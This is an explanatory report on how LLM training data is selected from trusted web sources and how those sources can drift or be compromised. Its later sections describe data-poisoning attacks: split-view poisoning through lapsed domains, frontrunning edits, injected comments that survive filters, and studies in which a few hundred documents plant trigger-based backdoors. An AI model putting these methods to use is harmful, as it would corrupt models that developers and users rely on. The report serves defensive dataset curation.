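# When trusted sources of AI training data change or are compromised

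## How training data comes to depend on trusted sources

A large language model learns to write and answer questions by processing an enormous amount of text. Developers measure that text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts a typical training set at between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. No developer has the staff to read that much, so developers choose most of it by source and by automatic rule. They include collections with a good reputation, exclude sites with a bad one, and use software to sort the rest.

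Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that runs an automated collection of billions of web pages, called a crawl, roughly once a month and gives the copies away. According to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), Common Crawl's archive underlies most of the well-known open training sets and the web portions of the training data for the GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM models. The latest crawl ran for two weeks and captured 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains (Common Crawl, *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026).

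A domain is the registered name of a site, the "example.org" part of a web address. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) explains that domains are leased for short periods and that the holder must keep paying to renew them. If the holder stops paying, the registration lapses, and someone else may be able to register the name. The new holder then controls what every old address under that name returns.

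### One page on its way into a model

Suppose the health department of a rural county publishes a page on testing private wells, under the county's own domain. A crawler has to fetch the page before any filter can select it for training data. In a reply to *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* (Thrush, 2022), the Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel explained how the organisation picks pages. It keeps a database of candidate addresses from the previous crawl, a small side crawl and the site maps that websites publish, and it removes addresses that the crawler has not seen for 13 months. Before each crawl, software scores every candidate. The score starts from a ranking signal for the page, rises a little with each day since the last fetch, and falls a little with each day since the crawler last saw the address. It also falls if the page was missing or unchanged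 at the last visit. The software skips pages with low scores and any pages beyond a set limit for their domain.

The source's name first matters when Common Crawl limits how many addresses from each domain enter the database. The limit depends on the domain's harmonic centrality, a measure of how few link hops separate it from all the other domains on the web. If state agencies, schools and newspapers link to the county's site, it gets a higher limit than an isolated site would. Those links can remain for years, so the ranking partly reflects what the site used to be.

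Burns, who works for Common Crawl, writes in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (2026) that the crawler visits highly ranked sites more often, so they appear in more of the archives and therefore take up more of the training data. The last step is only partly true, because developers usually delete repeated captures of the same page. A site that the crawler visits every month gains little from the repetition alone, but it does gain from having more of its different pages in the archive.

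Paris and colleagues, who also work for Common Crawl, estimated how stable the set of visited domains is. They modelled the web as an urn from which each crawl draws a sample, with new items replacing some of the old ones between crawls. An urn with a core of domains that every crawl captures and a remainder that comes and goes fitted the crawls of 2020 to 2025 better than one uniform population did. The core came to about 40% of all domains, but it makes up a larger share of any single crawl because the crawler catches only some of the remainder. The core is an idealisation fitted to counts, and nobody has published it as a list of sites. Still, it suggests that a large group of domains gets into the archive month after month without anyone choosing them again.

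The archive stores raw page files. Extraction software strips out the formatting code, headers, footers and advertisements, and keeps the main text. Filters then remove nearly all of this text. The Allen Institute for AI published the full recipe for its open model in *Olmo 3* (2025), with counts for each step of processing the web data.

| Step in *Olmo 3* | Pages left | Basis of the decision |
|---|---|---|
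| Text from 104 crawls, up to December 2024 | 252.6 billion | None yet |
| Blocklist, then filters for length, symbols, repetition, spam and language | 38.8 billion | Web address first, then text |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | Hash of the text |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | Similarity of text, then crawl date |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | Text |
| Selection and weighting | 3.15 billion | Topic and quality score |

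About one page in eighty reaches the model. Only one of these steps, the blocklist of spam and adult sites, explicitly uses the source's name. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual dataset, applies its blocklist even earlier, before text extraction. How much a blocklist removes depends on what earlier steps have removed. In *CuraWeb* (2026), another recent English dataset, removing exact copies cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and an extended blocklist then removed only another 5.5%. For most of the web, then, having a good name mostly means not being on a blocklist. Nobody has to vouch for the county's page on wells. It passes because its domain isn't listed, and it would still pass if the domain changed hands, until someone noticed and added it.

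The copy-removal steps use a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if any part of the file changes. Two pages with the same hash have the same text, so the developer can delete one without comparing them word by word. Hashes are also useful for security, because a developer who recorded a file's hash last year can check whether today's file is identical, although the hash can't show whether the original was any good.

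Finding near-copies requires a looser comparison. The Olmo developers kept the most recent capture from each cluster of near-identical pages. If the county has revised its page slightly over the years, the model learns from the latest revision in the archive.

In the last step, weighting, the Olmo developers sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, using a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page's text. They then repeated the best material up to seven times. In their example, the lowest 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times each. The classifier doesn't use the site's name, but reputation can still affect the scores through the examples of good writing from which a filter learns. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early case in which the makers of CCNet, a filtered subset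 of Common Crawl, trained their filter on Wikipedia, so it rated every other site by its similarity to one trusted source.

Developers openly select sources by name when they add whole collections alongside the general web crawl. *Olmo 3* has separate portions for academic papers, program code, mathematical web pages and Wikipedia, each with its own weight. The mathematical collection supplied 34.1 billion tokens and takes up 152 billion in the final mix, so the average token appears more than four times. The general web portion shrank from 8.14 trillion tokens to 4.51 trillion. Well-known sources do not always get a heavy weight. Carlini and colleagues report that Wikipedia made up over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an influential earlier language model. It makes up 0.04% of the main *Olmo 3* mix. At a later stage of training, questions and answers that another model wrote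 from Wikipedia passages make up 3% of the text.

### Indexes and snapshots

Users receive a finished dataset as either a snapshot or an index. A snapshot is a fixed copy of the content, which the maker collects once and distributes to everyone. Common Crawl and Wikipedia both publish snapshots at regular intervals. A dataset index, as Carlini and colleagues describe it, is a list of web addresses, each paired with a label or caption. Each user downloads the content some time after the maker viewed it, and gets whatever the address serves at that time. The best-known example is LAION-5B, a list of five billion image addresses with captions, which developers use to train models that connect pictures with text.

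Dataset makers may publish an index of web addresses instead of the data itself, partly to reduce costs and protect privacy. The images behind LAION-5B come to several hundred terabytes, which somebody would have to store and send to every user, whereas a list of addresses is small. If a person removes a photograph of themselves from a website, later users of an index will not receive it, but it stays in every copy of a snapshot.

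Copyright is the third reason to publish a list of addresses instead of a snapshot, and the pressure from it is growing. Publishing a snapshot means distributing copies of other people's work, which a list avoids. Common Crawl is now in a dispute over this. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reported in June that American digital news publishers had raised "significant legal concerns". Makers can instead copy only what the law plainly allows. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* records that The Pile, a widely used training set, went offline and that its replacement holds eight terabytes of text in the public domain or under open licences. This approach removes the legal reason for publishing only a list, but it leaves out much of the web.

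With an index, two developers who download the same named dataset in different months can train on different content. With a snapshot, everyone gets the same content, including anything that was wrong on the day of the copy. Snapshots also go out of date. *Olmo 3* came out in late 2025 with a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, so later corrections never reached the model through that copy.

### A fixed name and changing content

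Both forms share one weakness, which is the central problem in keeping a set of sources sound. People trust a source by its name, but training uses whatever is served under that name on the day of collection. The county's domain earned its links, and perhaps a place on a domain allowlist (a list of sites whose content a developer accepts because it trusts them), through years of careful work by particular people. The crawler requests an address and stores what it receives without checking who produced the content or how carefully.

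Crawl records don't necessarily show that a page has been replaced, either. Paris and colleagues observe that when an address disappears for several crawls and then returns, it may hold the old page or a new one, and their counts cannot distinguish the two. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from four countries, advises organisations to use only data from authoritative sources as far as possible, and to verify with hashes that nobody has altered it in storage or transit. Both measures are sensible, but a domain name doesn't guarantee that a trusted organisation still controls the source, and a hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed.

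The main security worry is data poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that a model trained on it behaves wrongly. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. The model otherwise works normally, so a backdoor is hard to find by ordinary testing. A small amount of poisoned data can be enough. Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M, an index of some 400 million images, after replacing 1,000 of them, or 0.00025%. The attack changed the model's label for a chosen picture 60% of the time. These figures are for models that match images with captions and do not carry over directly to language models, but they show that a dataset's size is weak protection.

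### Four kinds of change

A trusted name can come to stand for something else in four ways, and only some of them are attacks.

The domain may get a new owner, and its old reputation is then no longer evidence about who runs it. For example, a charity might close and let its registration lapse, and a stranger might register the name. The stranger may be a business that liked the name, or an attacker who wants to change what a listed address serves after the dataset's maker has approved it. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning.

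An attacker may take over an account while the rest of the site stays the same. For example, someone might steal a respected software maintainer's password and publish altered code under the maintainer's name. Account takeover is always an attack on the account's holder, but the thief may only want money and have no interest in AI models.

A page may be wrong for only a short time, as when an anonymous editor puts a false drug dose into a Wikipedia article and another editor removes it ten minutes later. The false dose can be an honest mistake or ordinary vandalism. It is frontrunning poisoning if the editor adds it shortly before a snapshot so that the copy preserves the error. A snapshot taken during those ten minutes would include the false dose whatever the editor intended.

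Finally, the owner may stay the same but behave differently, which is called source drift. For example, a local newspaper might keep its publisher and domain but start to fill its pages with machine-written articles. Usually no one means any harm, but an owner can also slant a site on purpose, and that is an attack even though no one has broken in.

Trusted sources probably often drift without anyone intending harm. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the errors of AI-text detectors. They estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was lowest, at 11.6%, among the few hundred most central domains, which include Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and the European Union. They also cite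 an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, in which about 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly at small local papers.

The study shows that the text on well-connected domains has changed considerably within four years, a shorter period than the twelve years of crawls used for *CuraWeb*. Machine-written text is not necessarily false, and the study counts pages without tracking who owns the sites, so it cannot distinguish established sites that changed how they publish from new sites or sites with new owners. Several of the most central domains are also publishing platforms, where many authors share one domain name.

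## Scoring sources with allowlists, reputation weights and quality classifiers

Developers judge sources using manually compiled lists, link counts, reader votes, discussions among Wikipedia editors, and small models that score the text of each page. These methods measure different things at different times. None of them directly measures whether a source is honest and careful today, so a score can stay the same while the source gets worse. The maintainer of a set of sources has to know what a score measured, and when, to judge how much it is worth.

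### Allowlists and blocklists

A domain allowlist records someone's opinion of a site on the day they added it. If the site later gets a new owner or a careless editor, the entry stays until someone removes it. A blocklist misses a bad site until someone adds it. Many lists also contain only names, so a maintainer who inherits one can't tell when each entry was added or last checked, or why anyone originally trusted the site.

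The Allen Institute chose sites by hand when collecting academic papers for *Olmo 3*, though it didn't restrict the model's general web text to an allowlist. It started its own crawler from academic sites and paper repositories, and gathered 238 million PDF documents. Choosing these starting points involved judging the sites, but not each document the crawler went on to find. The developers also discarded documents in which spam or search-marketing keywords made up more than 0.4% of the words. After further filters for language, private information and badly formed text, they kept 108 million documents.

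Some developers exclude text by date instead of by source. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project known as DCLM that compares ways of building training sets, left out every crawl from 2023 onwards to avoid large amounts of text written by language models. This protects against one kind of source drift without anyone having to find the sites that changed. It also excludes all the reliable text published after 2022, including corrections to older pages.

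### Links and votes

Link-based ranking scores a site by the links it receives from other sites. PageRank, the best-known version, gives high scores to pages linked from other high-scoring pages. Like Common Crawl's harmonic centrality, it relies on links that may be years old, so its scores may not reflect a change in a site's owner or standards.

There is also little evidence that well-linked sites supply better training text. The DCLM researchers divided filtered web text into five groups by the PageRank of the host and trained a small model on each. The models' average scores on 22 test tasks ranged from 26.1 to 27.3, with the lowest score coming from the best-linked group. A model trained on a random sample from all five groups scored 27.8. The gaps are small, and the researchers could not fully explore how much scores vary between training runs, so the order of the groups may mean little.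 But if links were a good guide to quality, the best-linked group should have scored clearly higher than the others.

User votes measure what a crowd liked at the time. In 2019 OpenAI built WebText, the training set for GPT-2, from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, roughly upvotes minus downvotes. This gave OpenAI the judgement of many readers at almost no cost. But those readers voted on each page as it was then, and they don't go back to withdraw their votes when a site changes hands. People may also vote for a page because it is funny or infuriating, which is little evidence of its reliability.

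Reddit votes still affect training data, but less directly. Developers now use them to choose the examples of good writing that a quality classifier learns from.

### Ratings by Wikipedia editors

Wikipedia editors rate news sites and other publications by how far an article may rely on them. Wikipedia's article *Perennial sources list* dates the list of ratings to 2018 and says that editors settle each rating by public discussion. The top category is "generally reliable", and the lower ones include "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". According to the article, the ratings do not approve a source in advance for every use. The list itself, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, covers only sources that editors have repeatedly raised for discussion. A county health department may never appear on it, though its page on testing wells is probably sound, and its absence would not show whether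 it is reliable.

These ratings have two features that most allowlists lack. First, they are dated, so a reader can see how old a judgement is and look up the reasons. The entry for Urban Dictionary in *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/8*, for example, gives 2020 as the year of the last discussion. Second, editors can split a rating by period. *Wikipedia Wisely Downgrades CNET Reliability Score After Lazy AI Screw Ups*, a Techdirt article, reports that the technology site CNET, then owned by the media company Red Ventures, lost its "generally reliable" rating after it repeatedly published automated articles. In January 2024, an editor on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard proposed a common rating for Red Ventures publications that would apply to ZDNet and Lonely Planet only from the date when Red Ventures bought them (*Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 430*, 2024). The proposal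 left out Metacritic, TV Guide and GameSpot, which the company had owned only briefly before selling them in 2022.

When a source changes owners but keeps its name, it is sensible to score its old and new content separately. An old ZDNet article keeps its original publisher's reputation, while a new one is judged by the new owner's conduct. A training set that spans twelve years of crawls needs the same distinction, which can't be made with a plain list of domains.

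The ratings still lag behind events. Wikipedia editors downgraded CNET after the automated articles had appeared and journalists had reported on them. A crawl between publication and the downgrade would have captured the articles under the old rating. Editors also rate publications on whether they can support a claim in an encyclopaedia, and a developer who wants examples of everyday conversation has good reason to use sources that Wikipedia would reject.

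### Weights that repeat favoured sources

A reputation weight gives a source extra influence in training, usually by repeating its text. Despite its name, the weight in recent practice mostly measures how much adding text from the source improves test scores, rather than how trustworthy someone has judged the source to be.

The *Olmo 3* developers chose their weights by experiment. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures of sources and topics, and measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to test questions. For each task, they fitted a formula that predicts the result from the mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, allowing any source to repeat at most about four to seven times. The chosen mixture favours science, mathematics and software among the web topics, and Python among the programming languages. When they tested the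 new mixture of web topics on larger models with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the average result improved, but results on 13 of 54 tasks were slightly worse.

The weights partly reflect an earlier version of the data. The developers hadn't finished their own web collection, so they ran the first round on DCLM's and expected the preferences to carry over. They then froze that part of the mixture and tuned the later sources around it. This saves a lot of computing, but a frozen weight stays the same even if the pages it applies to change. The test questions probably don't cover nitrate in well water, so a false safety limit for it could enter a favoured topic without affecting any weight.

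Weights for the same source also vary between recipes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on the Allen Institute's previous model, describes a late training stage that repeats Wikipedia text four times. The main *Olmo 3* mix uses less than one full copy (2.51 billion of 3.69 billion tokens), although Wikipedia had not become less trustworthy.

The DCLM researchers tested whether adding well-regarded sources to filtered web text improves models. They trained some models on the web text alone and others on a mixture with one third from Wikipedia, books, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, scientific papers and program code. The additions raised the average score by 1.4 to 2.2 points for three older web datasets and lowered it by 1.2 points for DCLM's own, more strictly filtered one. So trusted collections seem to help mainly by making up for poor filtering. The models were small and the tests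 covered mainly language and general knowledge, so the result is weaker evidence about code and mathematics, for which the researchers later added special collections.

A source's weight matters for security because the model trains more often on the errors in a heavily weighted source. If a false sentence enters a page that the developer repeats seven times, the model trains on that sentence seven times.

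### How a quality classifier works

Developers build a quality classifier by collecting examples of good and bad pages and training a small model to tell them apart. The model has to be fast enough to run on billions of pages.

The examples for FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of the 15-trillion-token FineWeb dataset, came from a larger model. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the developers asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate 460,000 random pages from one crawl in early 2024 on a scale from 0 to 5. The instructions award one point for some basic information relevant to education, even among adverts, and further points for text that suits a school curriculum and presents its subject well. No point depends on whether the statements are true or who published them. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses the same wording,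 adding only information about the language.

Rating every page with Llama would have cost too much, so the developers trained a cheaper model to predict its ratings. An existing embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers that represents its content. The developers then fitted a formula that predicts Llama's rating from those numbers, using 410,000 of the rated pages and keeping 50,000 to test it. They round the predicted rating to a whole number and keep pages that score 3 or more. On the test pages, the cheaper model scored 82% on a measure of agreement with Llama that accounts for both pages wrongly kept and pages wrongly dropped, but Llama's own ratings can be wrong.

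The filter cut 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A model trained on the result answered 57% of school-style science questions correctly instead of 46%, so the classifier works for that purpose.

DCLM uses a simpler program, fastText, which learns how strongly each word and pair of neighbouring words suggests a good page. The researchers gave it 200,000 good examples and 200,000 bad ones. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, which *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score* (2026) describes as a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training assistants. The other half came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers kept questions that had at least three comments and whose highest-voted answer scored at least 5, and joined each question to that answer. The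 bad examples were random web pages.

For each new page, the program estimates the probability that it belongs with the good examples, and the developers keep the top 10%. This combination averaged 41.0 across the test tasks. Using Wikipedia as the good examples gave 35.7, and using a later collection modeled on WebText gave 34.7.

Dolma 3, the data collection behind *Olmo 3*, uses the same method and adds two sets of conversations with AI assistants to the good examples. The developers rank each page only against others on the same topic, such as plumbing, so that subjects the classifier scores highly don't fill the whole dataset.

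Developers calculate quality classifier scores when they build the dataset, from the text actually captured, so the scores are much more current than a link or an old vote. But the standard of quality is only as recent as the examples used to train the classifier. Dolma 3 came out in 2025, and the Reddit answers it uses as examples come from a collection published in 2019.

### Why a changed page can keep its score

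Suppose a new owner takes over the county's domain and keeps the page on wells, but changes "test your well every year" to "test your well every ten years". The page's score hardly changes, because the text is just as fluent and nearly identical, and neither classifier takes the domain, the owner or the previous version as input. The page could well stay in the top group and still be repeated seven times.

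Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the mathematics behind this kind of score. Let H be how likely a given text is among the good examples and L how likely it is among ordinary web pages. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of both, gives the page the score

H / (H + L)

A text that is four times as likely among the good examples as among the others gets a score of 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. Truth could affect this score only indirectly, if false pages tended to differ in wording from the good examples, as much spam does. A careful-looking page with one wrong number does not differ in that way.

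*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) shows which words most affect the DCLM classifier's score. Those that raise it most include "Why", "Answer:", "Additionally," and "assistant.", while those that lower it include "Posted", "Comments" and "2012". These words reflect a page's format, so they separate a tidy explanation from a cluttered old blog page quite well but can't be used to tell who wrote the explanation.

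Research in 2025 and 2026 has measured how much style alone can shift a quality score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to preserve the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two related Nvidia classifiers shifted more. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas. The FineWeb-Edu decision changed from reject to keep for 6% or 7% of pages (the paper gives both figures). The researchers acknowledge that the model may have improved or damaged some pages, so the percentages are approximate, but the shift is too consistent to be an accident of rewriting.

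To find the cause, the researchers had three students each rate 100 pages by the FineWeb-Edu instructions. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the Llama model's. The small classifier's inflated scores therefore come partly from the Llama model, which supplied its training examples. The researchers had picked pages that rewriting affected strongly, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

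Nait Saada and colleagues reached a similar view with a different test. They reasoned that if a filter ranks text by real quality, a model trained on the cleaner part should do better even on the messier part, because clean text is easier to learn from. They saw this when they mixed clean and deliberately damaged documents, but not when a classifier had ranked the documents. They conclude that classifier scores reflect something closer to similarity of style or subject. The filters improved test results in most of their experiments, so they object to calling the score "quality" but don't advise developers to stop filtering.

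The results may be good partly because the classifiers favour text that looks like the tests. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a French-English model, hid 35 documents of test material in a large web collection and ranked all the documents with four classifiers. The classifiers that make training more efficient also tended to rank the test material higher.

Quality classifiers can also give good pages low scores. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier built like DCLM's and found well-formed, informative pages to which it gave a 0% chance of being good. The likely explanation is that news-style articles are common among the random web pages used as bad examples and almost absent from the good ones, so a respectable local newspaper can score badly because of its style.

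Developers have tried to make the classifiers more robust. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a classifier trained on examples of bad text from more varied sources, then retrained in rounds on its own decisions. This should help it handle ordinary variety in web text, but it gives the classifier no information about who owns a site or whether its text is accurate.

A falling score is therefore an unreliable sign that a source has changed. The score will probably fall if the new owner replaces the county's pages with casino adverts, but it may also fall because an honest site changed its page layout. It may even rise if a language model takes over the writing.

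### Auditing a filter chain

Many sites also publish readers' comments below their articles, so a domain's good reputation extends to text its owner didn't write. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such text would reach a training set. They took copies of pages from a December 2025 crawl, replaced existing comments with short questions and answers of their own, and ran the copies through Dolma 3's text extraction and filters. They posted nothing on live sites for these estimates.

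The table shows what happens to 100,000 crawled pages at the rates they measured.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The inserted text survives extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Rules on web address, length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 704 |
| Language filter for English | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of the pages they receive, and the whole chain passes about 0.13% of crawled pages. The quality filter removes the smallest share of the three, passing nearly half of the pages it receives. The language filter removes a larger share, presumably because many crawled pages aren't in English, which is unrelated to whether somebody tampered with them.

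The low overall figure is therefore weak evidence that the filters recognise bad material. As a check, Graf and colleagues ran the pages with their original comments through the three filters, and 7.2% passed, not much more than the 5.5% of pages with inserted text. The difference is probably small because the filters score the whole document, and the inserted text is only a small part of it. The insertions averaged 37.5 words, or a little over 200 characters, while the extracted pages in DCLM's sample averaged about 3,200 characters, so the page owner's article mostly determines the score.

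Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of all crawled pages, while the second is a share of a collection from which most crawled pages had already been removed. The 0.13% also depends on the assumption that someone could add text to every page with comments. In a larger count by the same researchers, only about 23% of such pages had a form that didn't require an account. If only those pages were open and the other rates held, the figure would drop to about 0.03%. Sites may also have protections that a saved page doesn't show. The rates come from one crawl and one set of filters, so another developer would have to repeat the audit on their own system.

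Even the lower figure would mean many pages in a crawl of two billion. How closely to watch each source also depends partly on whether a model would learn anything from those pages.

Graf and colleagues searched 330,567 saved pages for programmatic adverts, which an advertising network chooses automatically when someone opens a page. They found over a million advert slots but no adverts in text form. Almost all the slots were empty, because a crawler like Common Crawl's saves the page without running the code that fetches the advert. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but usually inside a separate frame whose text doesn't become part of the page. The little text that did appear came from the advertising software, not advertisers. The researchers left out sponsored articles and other adverts that the site's owner places by hand, so those need a separate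 check.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text to improve it before training, but this is only a partial filter because a good paraphrase preserves the original's claims, even false ones. When Graf and colleagues rewrote pages in an encyclopaedic style, strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, while plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

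Their main suggestions are to separate comments from the main text during extraction and to give less weight to pages where anyone can add text without an account. Treating comments separately seems better than deleting them. The answers on a forum are comments, and DCLM's classifier selects forums heavily, so deleting all user-written text would remove much of the text it scores highest.

### Judging by source, by text or by both

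Judging pages by their text works well on ordinary measures of performance. *Predictive Data Selection* compared several selection methods using models with one billion parameters. Random selection averaged 28.1 across seven tasks, and selecting whole domains by a statistical measure of their usefulness averaged 28.6. The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, which select individual pages, averaged 31.1 and 31.2, and the paper's own page-level method averaged 33.4. Selecting whole domains includes the poor pages on good domains and may miss excellent pages on the others. Text filters can also accept pages from unknown sites, and they score each page again whenever the developer builds a dataset.

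Classifiers still favor some sources over others. In the same comparison, Wikipedia made up 0.36% of a random sample and 0.85% of what FineWeb-Edu's classifier selected. The largest sources in DCLM's selection were a physics forum, a mathematics question site and Reddit, where thousands of people write under one domain name. A developer who never drew up a list of trusted sites therefore still relies on particular sites, without having chosen them or checked who runs them.

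Judging by source is cruder, but it can take account of facts that a person finds outside the text, such as that a charity has closed, a newspaper has a new owner, or a company has started to publish automated articles. The developer can also reverse a judgement about a source. If the county loses control of its domain in May, the developer can drop everything captured from it since then, including pages that read well. A text filter can't connect those pages with each other.

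The two methods catch different failures, so it makes sense to use both. Pages from trusted sources should still go through the text filters, and doubts about who controls a site still matter when its text scores well. Nobody can investigate 34 million domains, so developers should focus human checks on sources that they include by name, repeat in the training data, exempt from a filter, or use to train the classifier. Text filters and a blocklist are a reasonable compromise for the rest of the web, where each page has little influence.

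A page from an unchecked domain can still earn seven repetitions on its text score alone. A developer could close much of this gap by listing the domains that contribute the most repeated text after weighting, then checking those too. That list would be far shorter than the list of all domains, and it would show which domains the dataset relies on most, whether or not anyone planned it.

### What to record for each source

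A check is of little use a year later if nobody wrote down what it found, so each source with a special privilege should have a short record of why it is trusted, when it was checked and who controls it. The table shows an example for the county's pages on wells, with invented details.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| What the entry covers | The health department's section of the county site, without readers' comments |
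| Basis of trust | A staff member compared ten pages with state guidance and found no conflicts |
| Date of that evidence | 12 March 2026 |
| Who controls it | The county government; the department confirmed this by telephone |
| Date of the last check on control | 4 November 2026 |
| Privileges | Included by name, one copy, no exemption from filters |

The entry has two dates because control of the site and the accuracy of its advice can change separately. A quick check in November can confirm that the county still runs the site, but not that the advice is still right. With a single "last checked" date, the November check would make the March evidence about the advice look eight months newer than it is. A domain's registration can also lapse while the domain is still on the allowlist, and the date of the last check on control shows the longest that could have gone unnoticed.

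The "basis of trust" entry for a source should name specific evidence, such as "rated generally reliable by Wikipedia editors in 2020", so that the next maintainer can check whether the rating still stands. A word like "reputable" can't go out of date, so nobody would have a reason to revise it. If the basis is a classifier score, the entry should make that clear, because it means nobody has checked the source.

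How specific the entry for control needs to be depends on the source. For a county website, naming the domain's owner is enough. For a software project or a forum, control may rest with the holder of one account, whose posts the domain's owner may never read. When a publication changes hands, the maintainer should close the old entry with an end date and open a new one, much as the Wikipedia editor proposed for ZDNet. Pages from before the sale can then keep their standing while the new owner earns a separate one.

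For all the other sources, the developer can at least keep the metadata that the crawl already supplies. DCLM stores each page's web address, the date of capture, the server's network address and a hash of the content. These fields don't identify the owner or explain why a source should be trusted, but if a domain is found to have changed owners on a known date, the developer can use them to find every page captured from it after that date.

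Developers should also keep a record for the classifier. The examples of good text used to train it are a trusted source with unusually wide influence, because they affect the score of every page in the dataset. The record should list the examples' origin and collection date, the model or group of voters that judged them, and the cut-off the developer applied.

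## Deciding which sources to watch most closely

A developer with thousands of sources can't check them all every week, so it makes sense to start with those where a bad change could do the most harm. The harm depends on how much altered text could reach the model and how that amount would affect it. Researchers have measured these effects by training models on deliberately bad data. Their results show that ranking sources by their share of the dataset can put the wrong ones first.

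### Four features to compare

Size is the amount of a source's text that remains after filtering. A developer should measure it within each language as well as overall, because a source that makes up very little of the whole dataset can still supply much of the text a model learns from in one language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which compares web-crawl data with a database of state-run media, reports that state-run outlets supply as much as 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur.

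Weight multiplies size, because the model trains on every repeated copy of an altered page.

Openness depends on who can change the text and how soon someone else would notice. Anyone can edit most pages on Wikipedia, while perhaps three employees can edit a county's website. But an outsider can suddenly gain control of a closed site if its domain registration lapses or someone steals a password. The maintainer should therefore estimate, for each source, how many pages an outsider could change on an ordinary day and how many a new owner or an account thief could change.

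The last feature is the number of datasets built on the source. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely download the largest image indexes in full, because they mostly use smaller datasets drawn from them. Two of these, the Public Multimodal Dataset and LAION-Aesthetics, consist almost entirely of images from the English part of LAION-5B. Download counts for LAION-5B therefore understate how many models depend on it. Similarly, Wikipedia supplies all the text in WikiText and 1.5% of The Pile, and several image indexes list many pictures from its articles. A developer who counts only the portion labelled "Wikipedia" will miss the Wikipedia content that comes through other datasets.

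### How much bad text it takes

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 0.1% of those tokens (100 million) came from documents written to cause one particular effect. Each model then went through clean post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant.

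Some models learned to produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared, and others to repeat private text from their instructions. A third group learned to favour one side in comparisons, such as which of two printer brands is more reliable, without any trigger. All three effects lasted through post-training. An attempt to make models obey harmful requests failed because the models had never learned to answer such requests coherently, not because post-training removed the behaviour. The gibberish effect lasted even when the bad text was only one million tokens, or 0.001% of the total. Without the trigger, those models wrote as normally as clean ones.

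All of these models trained on the same amount of text, so a given share always meant the same number of tokens, and the results couldn't show whether the share or the number mattered. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and generally gave larger models more text, as developers do in practice. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

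The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the researchers didn't see it work with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect was about equally strong in both. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model, which means training it further on a small, specialised dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

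A small number of altered pictures can also be enough to affect an image model. Carlini and colleagues changed a model's label for one picture by altering 1,000 pictures in its training data. In a second version of the test, they altered the same number to make a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe, with a success rate above 90%. They changed only the pictures because someone who takes over an image's web address can't edit the captions in the published index.

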